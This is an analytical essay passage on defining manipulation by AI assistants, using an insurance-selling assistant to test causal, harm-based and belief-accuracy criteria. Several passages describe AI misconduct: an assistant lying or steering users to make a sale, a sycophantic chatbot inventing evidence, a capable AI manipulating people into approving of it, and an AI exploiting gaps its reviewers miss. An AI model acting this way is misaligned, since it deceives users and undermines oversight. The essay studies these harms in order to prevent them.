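A Bayesian receiver who knows the steering rule knows in advance that if she ends up 50% confident that the policy suits her, the chance that it does will be exactly 50%. The same is true at 0%, so the rule satisfies the principle. Silence and full disclosure also satisfy it. Satisfying the principle therefore shows that she can rely on her later opinion, but not that the assistant told her as much as it should have.

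The formula can detect the lying assistant only if the user understands the assistant and herself. If she knows that it recommends the policy to everyone and that she will believe it anyway, she should give the policy a 30% chance of suiting her, even if she learns that she will later be certain it does. The principle then fails, as it does for Ulysses. If she trusts the assistant completely, she expects her later certainty to be correct and sees no problem.

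Demski therefore distinguishes what a person does endorse from what she should endorse, and uses "legitimacy" for the latter. He lists dozens of features that might make reasoning legitimate. For example, the assumptions should be credible, and nobody should have shaped the reasoning to reach a particular conclusion. The steering assistant fails the last condition because it chose what to reveal to make a sale. So his fuller account detects steering, but it does so by examining aims and methods.

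Deference is also an imperfect guide to changes in deeply held beliefs. A devout woman may refuse to defer to a future self who has lost her faith, even through honest arguments. A guru's follower may defer to whatever the guru will teach her. One commenter on Demski's essay objected that people have conflicting ideas of legitimacy and so would reach different conclusions.

Demski would apply the idea to an AI's view of its own future beliefs. If the AI deferred to all of them, and expected people to tell it on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it would shut down on Tuesday. But it could also manipulate people into approving of what it had done, then treat their approval as proof that it was right. Demski would therefore train it to disregard feedback it got by manipulation. The AI would need some idea of manipulation to do this, and he hopes that people and AI could improve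 a roughly correct one together. He admits that overlooking some methods of manipulation could easily be catastrophic. Byrnes agrees that "legitimate" is probably a better word for what people want from an AI, but doesn't think it is a True Name.

### Letting many future selves judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano et al., 2021) suggests a way to avoid manipulation without having to recognise it. In its example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips. Five years later, she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes herself to making them. She can look back over those years and find nothing wrong. An AI that judged the advertisement by asking this future self would conclude that showing it was a good idea.

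Before she saw the advertisement, however, she could have watched many others that seemed just as harmless. Almost all the future selves those would have produced think a world full of paperclips is bad. The proposal lets all of these possible selves judge the action, not only the one it would create. They can question an honest AI about what would happen if she watched the paperclip advertisement, and most of them would reject it. Nobody has to know how the advertisement works, because the proposal relies on manipulation being rare unless someone plans it carefully.

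The judges come from a chain of delegation. The person first picks a version of herself from the near future whom she trusts, perhaps because that version is safe and well fed. That self picks a later one, and so on, until the last understands enough to judge distant consequences. Any of these selves can choose somebody else instead, including a trustworthy AI.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay shows how this limits an AI that knows how to change what a person values. Suppose the AI can give her a series of experiences that affect how much she cares about cats compared with dogs. The first moves her by 1/2 in either direction, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8, and so on. If the AI always pushed her toward cats, it could move her by almost 1. But if each direction was equally likely, her possible selves are spread evenly between 1 below her starting point and 1 above it. Their average is where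 she began, so the AI gains nothing from always pushing her toward cats.

The result depends on how much weight each possible self gets. If one experience would move her by 1 towards cats and none would move her towards dogs, giving equal weight to the selves who had it and those who didn't moves her by 1/2 towards cats. This holds whether the experience is a slick advertisement or a visit to an animal shelter that taught her something important. Averaging therefore gives less weight to unusual influences, which may include a good argument that few of her possible selves would ever hear.

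Christiano and colleagues raise a similar problem. Suppose breathing almost any mixture of gases except ordinary air would slowly drive people mad. Most of a person's possible selves would then be mad, and averaging across them would favour the mad selves' conclusions. Christiano and colleagues suggest giving more weight to conditions like those to which people are adapted. They also want the people who judge a possible future to be different from those who live in it, since an AI could otherwise succeed by making the inhabitants easy to please. They present this as their best guess and say it needs much more work.

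The proposal also needs an AI that answers questions honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) proves that no feedback-based training method that depends only on an AI's behaviour can guarantee this, even with perfect feedback. The AI may instead learn to give answers that people would judge to be true. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine the AI's internals, or methods that usually work but without a guarantee. Without an honest AI, the future selves might judge the paperclip advertisement on a false account of its effects.

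### Very capable AI and today's assistants

Byrnes wants a definition of manipulation that could guide an AI that is much better than humans at predicting how people will respond. If the definition missed even a few kinds of manipulation, such an AI could look for exactly those, and could also change the standards by which people judged it. None of the proposals so far would reliably prevent this. Byrnes has not proved that no definition could, but his argument is a good reason not to make such an AI's safety depend on one.

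A standard for today's insurance assistants can be much less exact. Investigators can compare what the assistant told a user with what it had read in her employment contract, and regulators can add rules as new tricks emerge. Courts decide whether drivers were careless without an exact definition of carelessness. Byrnes makes no claim about language models, since he works on a hypothetical AI that would resemble the human brain.

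His argument still has some force for current systems. A company that trains an assistant on its reviewers' verdicts may teach it to do whatever the reviewers fail to notice, so the company should keep some tests out of training and change them as the assistant changes. Some users also talk to an assistant for months about whether to have children or leave a religion. Their values may change as they talk, so a test may have no settled goals to rely on. Reviewers can still object if the assistant lies to these users or exploits their loneliness, but they may be unable to tell whether it should have left the users' values unchanged.

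## Preemption and overdetermination: when the influence made no difference

The but-for test can give the wrong result even when a user's values are settled and the assistant has plainly lied to her. Suppose a user's employer would pay her salary for a year if she fell ill. At three o'clock the assistant tells her that she has no such protection, and she buys an insurance policy. A salesman had planned to phone her at four with the same lie, which she would have believed, but he sees that she has already bought the policy and doesn't call. This is preemption, and the assistant's lie fails the but-for test because she would have bought the policy anyway.

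Suppose the policy suits a user who has no sick pay and few savings. A friend who knows her finances gives her sound reasons to buy it. The same evening, before she has decided, the assistant falsely tells her that the government is about to abolish sickness benefits. Either message alone would have convinced her, so her decision to buy is overdetermined and neither message passes the but-for test.

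A lie can also be redundant when nobody else is advising the user. Suppose the policy suits her and she would buy it if she knew the facts. The assistant has read her contract and could explain the facts, but instead it frightens her into buying by falsely claiming that one in three people her age will miss a year of work. The lie changes her decision compared with silence but not compared with the informed baseline, so it is benevolent, at least in its result.

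The informed baseline flags the purchase even though the salesman would have lied if the assistant hadn't, because a user who knew about her sick pay would have refused them both. But it would also flag the purchase if the assistant had kept quiet and the salesman had lied, so it can't show which of them misled her.

One simple fix is to treat the timing of the purchase as part of the outcome. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, an article on causation in epidemiology, courts count something as a cause if, without it, the outcome would not have happened or would have happened later. Without the assistant's lie, the user would have bought at four o'clock instead of three, so the lie counts as a cause. This doesn't help with the friend's advice, because that user would have bought the same evening either way. The fix also counts too many things as causes. If a slow website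 would have delayed the purchase until four, then a fast website was also a cause.

### Holding some of the facts fixed

A better repair comes from research on actual causation, which concerns whether one particular event caused another. An example is the claim that smoking caused David's cancer, as opposed to the general claim that smoking causes cancer. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes a natural way to deal with preemption, which is to ask whether the outcome would have depended on the cause if we ignored the backup. It is difficult to say exactly what we may ignore.

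The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential answer in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made it simpler and stricter. He describes a situation using variables, and equations that show how some of them depend on others. An event, or a combination of events, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

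- AC1: The event and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if they had kept their actual values and the event had been different, the outcome would not have happened.
- AC3: The cause contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

AC2 is the but-for test, except that some of the facts may be held fixed. If none are, it is the ordinary but-for test, so everything that passes the ordinary test still counts as a cause. AC3 removes irrelevant extras. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause.

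The salesman case needs four variables:

- L is 1 if the assistant lies and 0 if it says nothing.
- R is 1 if the salesman has the user on his list and is ready to lie to her.
- S is 1 if he actually phones and lies, which he does only if she hasn't already bought: S = R × (1 − L).
- D is 1 if she buys, which takes at least one lie: D = max(L, S).

The actual values are L = 1, R = 1, S = 0 and D = 1. If we change L to 0 and let everything else follow, S becomes 1 and she still buys. But AC2 lets us hold S at its actual value, which is 0 because the salesman never phoned. With L = 0 and S = 0, D is 0, so the assistant's lie is an actual cause of the purchase.

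The same reasoning doesn't make the salesman's readiness a cause. We could show that the purchase depended on R only by holding L at 0, which we can't do because the assistant did lie. With L = 1, she buys whether or not the salesman is ready. The definition treats the two liars differently, as most people would. In Halpern's own example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

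For the user with the helpful friend, let F be 1 if the friend gives her advice. Then D = max(L, F), and L, F and D are all 1. If we change only L to 0, she still buys because of F, and we can't hold F at 0 because the friend did speak. Likewise, if we change only F to 0, she still buys because of L. But if we change both to 0, she doesn't buy. The lie and the advice together are therefore a cause, and AC3 holds because neither meets AC2 by itself. Halpern calls each of them part of a cause, and notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one by his definition.

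The 2001 and 2005 versions counted the lie and the advice as two separate causes, because they allowed us to imagine that the friend had said nothing. Halpern dropped this allowance partly because it produced too many causes. In one of his examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to poison it. The 2005 version counts the antidote as a cause of the man's survival, because it would have saved him if the coffee had been poisoned. The 2015 version doesn't, although it still counts the antidote and the assassin's decision together as a cause.

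The benevolent lie needs no special treatment. Nobody was going to tell the user the facts, so D = L and the lie passes the ordinary but-for test. It looked redundant only in comparison with the informed baseline, a decision she was never going to make.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) restates the definition in a way that suits persuasion better. A is a cause of B if, given some fact C that is actually true, B would not have happened without A. Halpern's 2015 definition requires causes to be settings of variables, but the new one works with any theory of counterfactuals, including Lewis's, and can handle claims about what people believe, such as the paper's example that Alice would take a vaccine if she came to believe it was effective. An investigator could use it to ask whether a user's false belief about her sick pay caused the purchase, as well as whether the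 assistant's message did.

### Who chooses the variables

We got the right result in the salesman case because the model included S, the variable for whether he phoned. If we left S out and wrote D = max(L, R), the equations would be the same as those for the lie and the friend's advice, and the salesman's mere readiness would count as part of the cause. To tell preemption from overdetermination, we therefore need evidence of how the decision came about, such as the salesman's phone records.

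Adding variables can also change what counts as a cause in cases of overdetermination. Suppose we add a variable N for "the lie convinced her without any help from the friend", and write D = max(F, N). In fact N is 0, because the friend did help. If we hold N at 0 and remove the friend's advice, she doesn't buy, so the advice is a cause by itself, and the lie is no longer part of any cause. This model would help a company's lawyer, but the user's lawyer could build the opposite model, in which only the lie is a cause. Halpern discusses a forest fire with the same structure, started by both lightning and an arsonist's match, and considers this flexibility a virtue because the choice of variables reflects what we care about. That is reasonable for a forest fire, but the parties to a dispute over manipulation care about different things.

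The choice of variables can make trivial help count as a cause. Suppose a user has decided to buy a policy, and the assistant tells her that she can apply online instead of by phone. If one variable records how she applies, the tip is not a cause of the purchase, because she gets the policy either way. If applying online and applying by phone are separate variables, we can hold fixed that she didn't phone, and the tip becomes a cause. Halpern finds the same problem in a story about an engineer who switches a train between two tracks that lead to the same station. He responds by discounting abnormal situations, such as a train that takes neither track. He says he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition of causation correct, and tries only to show that his is useful.

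Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that Halpern's definition of causality draws the line between preemption and overdetermination in the wrong place. In his main example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and he dies. If Julie could have given him nothing, then changing her action alone would have saved him, so AC3, the definition's minimality condition, excludes Jane from the cause. But if the least Julie could have given was half a dose, both women would have had to act differently for Bob to live, so Jane becomes part of the cause, even though she did the same thing in both versions. If we replace Julie with two women who each give 99% of a lethal dose, Jane is again part of the cause, although her share of the poison is now smaller.

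Persuasive influences often add up, as doses of poison do. Suppose an assistant plays on a user's fears and gets her halfway to buying a policy, while her friend's advice would have been enough on its own. By Halpern's definition, the assistant played no part in her decision if the friend might have said nothing, but it did play a part if the friend would have recommended the policy at least half as strongly in any case. Whether the assistant contributed shouldn't depend on what the friend might have said instead.

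Dyrkolbotn's remedy is the principle that preemption requires proof. We should treat a possible cause as a real one unless an independent fact shows that something blocked it. In the salesman's case, phone records show that he never made the call. No such fact shows that the friend's advice blocked the assistant's appeal to fear, so the assistant should count as having contributed. Dyrkolbotn offers this principle as a condition for a good definition and leaves the definition itself to others. In disputes about assistants, it suggests that a company that admits its assistant lied should have to show that the lie had no effect, perhaps with evidence that the user never opened the message.

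Dyrkolbotn also objects to how Halpern's definition reaches the right answer about the bottle. To show that Suzy broke it, we have to imagine that she doesn't throw, Billy does, and his perfectly aimed rock misses, which the equations make impossible. In the insurance example, we likewise have to imagine a salesman who has a willing customer on his list and doesn't phone her. Dyrkolbotn would rather say that Billy didn't help to break the bottle because his rock never hit it. Both explanations give the same answer about the salesman, but Dyrkolbotn's is easier to defend to a court.

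### The same problem in defining harm

Philosophers who study harm have run into preemption too. On the most widely discussed account, an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it. The assistant's lie would then be harmless, because the user would have wasted the same money an hour later anyway. The account also classifies too many acts as harmful. If Alice decides not to give Bob golf clubs he would have enjoyed, he is worse off than if she had given them to him, but few people would say she harmed him. The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded from such difficulties that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that ideas without these problems should replace it. Byrnes similarly doubts that manipulation has a precise definition.

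Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think the idea can be saved by replacing the but-for test with Halpern's definition of actual causation and adding a default level of well-being. On their account, an act harms a person if it leads to an outcome below the default, and if doing it instead of some alternative was an actual cause of the person getting that outcome instead of a better one. Bob's default is to have no golf clubs, so Alice doesn't harm him by not giving him any. If Alice were a professional golfer and Bob were her caddy, and she had bought him clubs every season for years, his default might be to receive them, in which case she would harm him by stopping.

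For the user with sick pay, the natural default is that she keeps her money. We hold fixed that the salesman didn't phone. The assistant's lie is then an actual cause of her being worse off than in that default, so it harmed her.

For what they call strict harm, Beckers and colleagues also require that the alternative would not have led to something even worse. Suppose the salesman had been planning to sell her a useless policy at twice the price. If the assistant's only alternative was silence, its lie harmed her but did not strictly harm her, and the company could argue that the lie saved her money. But the assistant could also have told her about her sick pay, which would have protected her from the salesman too. Compared with that alternative, the lie did strictly harm her. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute over a self-driving car that swerves into a fence to avoid a worse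 crash. The injured driver says he could have avoided both the fence and the crash if the car had alerted him.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep the but-for comparison but make the person applying it choose a default action. The harm an act does is

expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual)),

where U(actual) is how well off the person is and U(default) is how well off she would have been under the default action. The formula counts only losses, so gains to some people can't cancel harm to others. They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of those who have it. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both treatments 80% of patients survive, but the second kills 10% of patients who would have lived without it, and the first kills nobody.

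In the golf-clubs case, Alice's default is to keep her clubs, so she does Bob no harm by keeping them. If she were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid, her default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him. An insurance assistant that fails to mention a user's sick pay harms her only if its default is to mention it. Both methods of defining harm therefore have the same problem as the informed baseline, because someone must first decide what the assistant owes the user.

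Richens and colleagues also consider a case of preemption, in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. The total harm is zero, because Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. To find the direct harm, they ignore the theft's effect on Eve and assume she does nothing, as actually happened. Without the theft, Bob would then still have his clubs, so Alice harmed him. This is the same step as holding the salesman's silence fixed, and it gives the same answer.

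The two groups disagree about how much freedom this leaves. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who can choose which effects to ignore can tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that direct harm and total harm are both real, and that people ask about each at different times. They compare two cases. In the first, a thief takes one dollar from Bob before another thief can take two. In the second, a woman shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. The equations are identical, but most people say the thief harmed Bob and the woman didn't, because she fired to prevent something worse.

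They also give a case in which Halpern's definition counts too much as harm. A soldier is drowning in view of two enemy sharpshooters. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, the officer's decision is an actual cause of the death, although no rescue could have succeeded. They conclude that being an actual cause of a bad outcome is necessary for an act to be harmful, but not sufficient. An assistant would be in the officer's position if it failed to warn a user about two salesmen, one or the other of whom would have fooled her whatever it said.

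For a user's complaint, direct harm seems the better measure, since the salesman's plans don't excuse the assistant's lie. A regulator deciding whether withdrawing the assistant would leave people better off needs to know the total harm.

### True messages with the same structure

Actual causation can establish whether the assistant brought about a decision, which matters for compensation and for deciding whether an attempt at manipulation succeeded, but it can't establish whether the influence was legitimate. Suppose the assistant truthfully tells a user that she has no sick pay, and she buys a policy that suits her. An honest salesman would have told her the same thing an hour later. If we reuse the equations for the lie, with L now standing for the true message, the calculation is identical, so the message is an actual cause of the purchase.

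| What the assistant tells the user | Would she have bought if it had said nothing? | Would she have bought if it had told her the facts? | Role of its message under Halpern's definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lie that preempts a salesman's lie | Yes | No | Cause |
| A lie, alongside a friend's sound advice | Yes | Yes | Part of a cause |
| A benevolent lie | No | Yes | Cause |
| The truth, before an honest salesman can | Yes | Yes | Cause |

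The last column doesn't distinguish lies from truths. The honest message is a cause by itself, while the lie that accompanied the friend's advice is only part of a cause.

We could instead ask whether the assistant's lying, rather than telling the truth, caused the purchase. This test distinguishes the lie that preempted the salesman's from the honest message, because the user would not have bought the policy if told the truth. But telling her the truth amounts to the informed baseline, so the test gives the same result as that baseline. It also doesn't count the benevolent lie as manipulation, because in that case she would have bought the policy even if told the truth.

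The benevolent lie also shows why a definition of harm based on outcomes can't replace an account of manipulation. Under either group's definition, the purchase didn't harm the user, because it left her better off, so anyone who thinks the assistant manipulated her has to object to its method. The invented statistic still caused process harm, and the lie may also cost her money later. If she moves to a job with generous sick pay, she may keep paying for the policy, since she never learned that it suited her only because she had no sick pay.

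### What averages hide

Preemption also affects experiments that compare users who talk to an assistant with users who don't. Suppose 100 users talk to an assistant, and it misleads 60 of them into buying a policy they don't need. Without the assistant, misleading advertisements would have persuaded 40 of those 60 and none of the other users. In a similar group without the assistant, 40 users therefore buy the policy. The measured effect is 20 purchases, although the assistant misled 60 users.

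That is the right figure for a regulator who wants to know how many wasted purchases would be prevented by removing the assistant but keeping the advertisements. But the assistant misled 60 people. The effect leaves out 40 of them because the advertisements would have misled them anyway.

Epidemiologists have studied the same gap for decades. Greenland and Robins distinguished etiologic cases from excess cases in the 1980s. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) defines an etiologic case as a person for whom an exposure, such as a chemical at work, was necessary for the disease to occur when it did. An excess case is a person who, without the exposure, would not have had the disease by the end of the study. Every excess case is also an etiologic case, but trials and similar studies count only excess cases. The insurance trial has 60 etiologic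 cases and 20 excess cases. *Causal models in epidemiology* explains that standard methods generally understate, by an unknown amount, the share of cases that an exposure caused.

The gap matters when a buyer seeks compensation. The assistant misled every buyer in its group, so the chance that it misled her is 100%. The chance that she would have kept her money without the assistant's influence is one in three (20 of 60). The company might present this second figure as the chance that its assistant was to blame, but *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls this kind of reasoning a common fallacy.

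Gatto and Campbell show that redundant cases of a disease become more common as its other causes do, and that they can make a real cause appear to have no effect. If the advertisements had been good enough to mislead all 60 buyers, the trial would have found that the assistant had no effect. A trial of the advertisements among people who use the assistant would have found no effect either. Each company could defend itself with a sound experiment, although removing both products would have saved 60 people from a bad purchase. The result also depends on when the trial ends. A trial of the assistant that ended before the advertisements appeared would have found that it caused 60 bad purchases.

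To find the hidden cases, an investigator has to work out what produced each person's decision. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for doing this in large models. In its example, a bank rejects all women outright and checks the credit of men only. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is refused. The bank would still have refused her if she had been a man, because she would have failed the credit check, or if her credit had been good, because she is a woman. So neither her sex nor her credit passes the but-for test. But if we hold fixed that she never failed a credit check, a man in her place would have got the loan, so her sex was the cause.

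Halpern's definition gives the same answer, but it becomes impractical to check in large models because there are so many possible sets of facts to hold fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues sample from those sets and give each possible cause a score. Their method needs a causal model to simulate what would have happened to each person. For the insurance assistant, the model would have to predict how individual users would have responded to advertisements that had no chance to persuade them.

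Research on what influences AI models has the same blind spot. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models admit when a user's suggestion has changed their answer. Each model gets a question with a suggested answer, then gets the same question four more times without the suggestion. If the model adopts the suggested answer, the suggestion counts as influential when the model repeats that answer at most once in the four later attempts, and as non-influential when it repeats it at least three times.

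By this measure, nine of the eleven leading models that Zhou and colleagues tested disclosed an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. One method of training smaller models to disclose their influences worked much better. It raised one model's accuracy from 49%, about the level of guessing, to 86%, averaged over influential and non-influential suggestions. The measure suits its purpose because a user who proposes an answer wants to know whether the model's agreement independently supports it.

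This measure is a but-for test, so it leaves out suggestions that reinforce an answer the model would have given anyway. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that "non-influential" means only that the answer didn't change, and that the model may still have relied on the suggestion. Their two-source experiments always used sources that disagreed. If a user and a web page both gave a model the same wrong answer, and either was enough to produce it, removing only one would leave the answer unchanged. The measure would count both as non-influential, although the model would not have given that answer if both were removed.

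## Whether more accurate beliefs are enough

A lie and a true message can play the same causal role in a purchase, but they usually affect the user's beliefs differently. The belief-accuracy criterion therefore counts influence as legitimate if it leaves the user's beliefs closer to the truth.

*how much can value learning be disentangled*, an essay on AI alignment, shows how someone might arrive at this criterion. An honest expert simplifies, leaves out details and stresses whatever will help the listener understand, and a skilled manipulator uses the same techniques. Truthfulness doesn't separate them either, because a manipulator can mislead people with true statements, or even by telling the whole truth in a well-chosen order. The essay suggests that the only difference seems to be whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better.

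An evaluator who uses this criterion doesn't need to know the assistant's aims or what the user would otherwise have decided. The evaluator can ask the user what she believes before and after the conversation and compare her answers with the facts. The criterion also works in cases of preemption. If the assistant convinces a user with sick pay that she has none, her belief is false whatever a salesman had planned to tell her an hour later.

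The criterion is harder to apply to the benevolent lie, because the lie makes the user's belief about the policy more accurate but her belief about how often people fall ill less accurate.

### Scoring the insurance example

The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, measures how far a probability is from the truth:

error = (p − x)²

Here p is the probability a person gives to a claim, and x is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The error is 0 for someone who is certain and right, 1 for someone who is certain and wrong, and 0.25 for anyone who answers 50%. A person minimizes her expected error by reporting what she believes.

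If the assistant says nothing, every user gives the policy a 30% chance of suiting her. The expected error is

0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21.

The 3/7 rule maximizes the number of Bayesian users who buy. Under this rule, 60% of users end up with a belief of 50%, and the other 40% correctly end up with a belief of zero. The expected error is 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.15. The table shows some other cases.

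| What the assistant does | What users then believe | Expected error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says nothing | 30% | 0.21 |
| Reveals everything | 100% or 0%, always correctly | 0 |
| Steers users who know its rule | 50% or 0% | 0.15 |
| Steers users who take "suitable" as certain | 100% or 0% | 0.30 |
| Tells everyone the policy suits them, and they believe it | 100% | 0.70 |

Steering therefore passes the test if users know the rule, because their beliefs are more accurate than if the assistant had said nothing. But their decisions are no better on average.

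Any other disclosure rule would pass too. If a receiver is Bayesian and has a correct prior, her expected error equals her error if told nothing minus the variance of her posteriors, here 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15. A variance can't be negative, so no disclosure rule can make her beliefs less accurate on average.

If users take "suitable" as proof, thirty in every hundred become certain of something false, and the expected error rises to 0.30, so steering fails. But a user has to misjudge the rule quite badly before it fails. Steering still passes if "suitable" leaves her anywhere between 50% and about 82% confident that the policy suits her. An assistant could exploit this by telling her that the policy "probably" suits her. If that leaves her 75% confident, she buys, and the expected error is only 0.19.

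Averaging over all users is too lenient, but scoring each user separately is too strict. With separate scoring, steering fails the test for the thirty users with sick pay who hear "suitable", because their error rises from 0.09 to 0.25 even if they know the rule. An honest assistant that has seen only bank statements also fails for these thirty people, because it sends the same messages. A doctor who correctly reports a test result that happens to be a false positive would fail too.

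Measuring how far an assistant falls short of the best it could have done works for beliefs as well as decisions. The steering assistant falls short by 0.15, and the assistant with only bank statements doesn't fall short at all. But this test is much stricter than requiring an assistant to improve people's beliefs.

### Correcting one mistake and leaving another

More accurate beliefs can also lead to a worse decision. A reply to the essay describes someone choosing between two options, such as two investment funds. She expects the first fund to return 1 and the second to return 2. They actually return 1/2 and 2/3, so she overestimates both but ranks them correctly. Somebody then shows her a lot of true data about the second fund and none about the first. She learns that the second returns about 2/3 but still expects 1 from the first, so she switches to the first, which returns less.

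Her total squared error falls from about 2.03 to 0.25, but her return falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Her two mistakes had cancelled out when she compared the funds, and correcting only one spoiled the comparison. By the reply's account, this would be manipulation if the informant did it on purpose. An insurer's assistant could do the same by listing every real exclusion in a rival's policy and none in the insurer's own.

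A defender of the criterion can answer that the evaluator scored the wrong beliefs. The investor's decision depended on which fund was better, and her belief about that went from true to false. This is a good answer, so the evaluator should score the belief that the decision depends on. But doing so doesn't help with steering, because the calculations for the insurance example already score that belief.

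### Hiding a truth to protect a truth

Suppose an assistant has good grounds for thinking that an insurance policy suits a user. Most people who buy the policy never make a claim, but that is no reason to refuse it, since most people who insure a house never have a fire. The assistant doesn't mention the claim rate because it expects her to conclude from it that the policy is a waste of money. She buys the policy for sound reasons and correctly believes that it suits her, though she might have rejected that belief if she had known the claim rate.

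Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this rational manipulation. In his example, Anna defends a strongly pro-choice position on abortion in a discussion with Bob. She knows some true facts about fetal development that she thinks would mislead him, and she keeps them to herself. His definition has five conditions:

- Anna aims to persuade Bob of a claim.
- She believes that the claim is true and rationally justified.
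- She knows a true fact that he might take as important evidence against it.
- She deliberately leaves the fact out because she fears it would mislead him.
- He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

Breakey argues that this wrongs Bob even if Anna is right about abortion. Bob presumably wants to decide using everything he would consider relevant, so he hasn't consented to her selection, which works only while he doesn't know about it. Even if Anna reasons better than Bob, that gives her no right to make his decisions for him. She has decided that he can't weigh a fact properly and has secretly weighed it for him, when she could have told him the fact and explained why it doesn't matter.

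Anna might reply that it is more important for Bob to believe the truth. Breakey accepts that this could justify her in a rare emergency, but says good results don't normally excuse overriding someone's consent. People also tend to overrate their own judgement, so someone who hides evidence for another person's good may be the one who is wrong.

An evaluator using the belief-accuracy criterion can detect some of this by waiting. Bob may abandon his belief when he comes across the missing facts, and he may then stop trusting Anna about other things, so a score taken a year later might be worse than one taken on the day. If he never learns the facts, his belief about abortion stays accurate in Anna's view and the score shows nothing wrong.

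Breakey accepts some omissions. Anna may concentrate on her best arguments if time is short, and a scientist needn't raise every conspiracy theory. A salesman whose role is obvious doesn't rationally manipulate his customers by presenting only one side, because they should expect it. Cases are harder when the role is unclear, as when a car salesman advises his best friend. An AI assistant that talks like an independent adviser and earns a commission is in much the same position.

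Rational manipulation therefore does involve a false belief, or at least an unwarranted one. Bob is mistaken about Anna, because he assumes she is telling him what she knows. If she had warned him that she would leave out anything she considered misleading, the last condition would not hold, and he could have looked for the missing facts elsewhere.

Persuading someone can wrong her even if the persuader hides nothing. Breakey cites the philosopher George Tsai, who argued in 2014 that rational persuasion can be paternalistic. In some decisions, it matters that a person makes the choice herself as well as that she chooses correctly. A woman who wants to work out for herself whether to leave her job might reasonably resent a friend who gives her a complete and correct analysis. But she would be objecting to his interference, and few people would say that he manipulated her. So Tsai's argument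 shows that influence can be disrespectful even when it leaves someone with accurate beliefs, but it doesn't show that such influence is manipulative.

### Honest mistakes

Legitimate influence doesn't have to make beliefs more accurate, because that requirement would make every honest mistake illegitimate. Suppose an employer introduces sick pay but keeps sending the assistant its old contracts. The assistant tells all the employees that they have no sick pay, which makes their beliefs less accurate. Averaging over users doesn't remove the error, because everyone gets the same wrong answer. The company that runs the assistant may have been careless not to check the dates, but the assistant hasn't manipulated anyone.

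*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) compares random errors with flattery in a simulation. A user starts out undecided about a question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A flattering chatbot reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if that means inventing evidence. A third chatbot makes random claims without regard to her opinion.

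Chandra and colleagues counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. If she assumes the chatbot is impartial, this almost never happens when it is, but happens half the time when it always flatters her. A chatbot that picks its claims at random also misleads some users, though less often. An accuracy score would show only that the flattering chatbot misleads more often than the random one, but most people would also see a difference in kind, because only the flattering one chooses its claims to suit the user's opinion.

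People can also ask for influence that makes their beliefs less accurate. A runner may ask her coach to tell her before a race that nobody can beat her. She will be overconfident for an hour, but he has only done what she asked.

### Changing the decision and not the belief

Gans (2026), in *Bayesian Non-Persuasion*, points out that rules against persuasion usually protect people's beliefs, but an institution can steer a decision without changing any belief by choosing the procedure that turns beliefs into actions. In his leading example, a judge instructing a jury can leave every juror's view of the facts unchanged and still affect the verdict by choosing among the permitted ways of stating the law. Jurors who think there is a 92% chance that the defendant is guilty might convict under one wording of the standard of proof and acquit under another.

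Courts do change these wordings. In 2022 Colorado revised its model instruction on reasonable doubt, adding a reference to a "real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty. Critics argue that this may lower the burden on prosecutors, according to *The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception*.

An insurance assistant could similarly ask a user either whether she is sure enough to buy the policy or whether she is sure enough to go without it. Suppose that people who hear the first question buy if they are at least 60% confident that the policy suits them, and people who hear the second buy if they are at least 40% confident. Neither question is improper, but by choosing between them, the assistant can decide whether a user who is between 40% and 60% confident buys the policy, without changing her Brier score.

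Gans finds that the gap in the rules is widest near the point where a decision changes. There, even a small shift in beliefs can change the decision, so little persuasion could go unnoticed, but the choice of procedure can still have its full effect. He also shows that the concave envelope, which measures what a sender gains by persuasion, also measures how exposed people are to this kind of steering.

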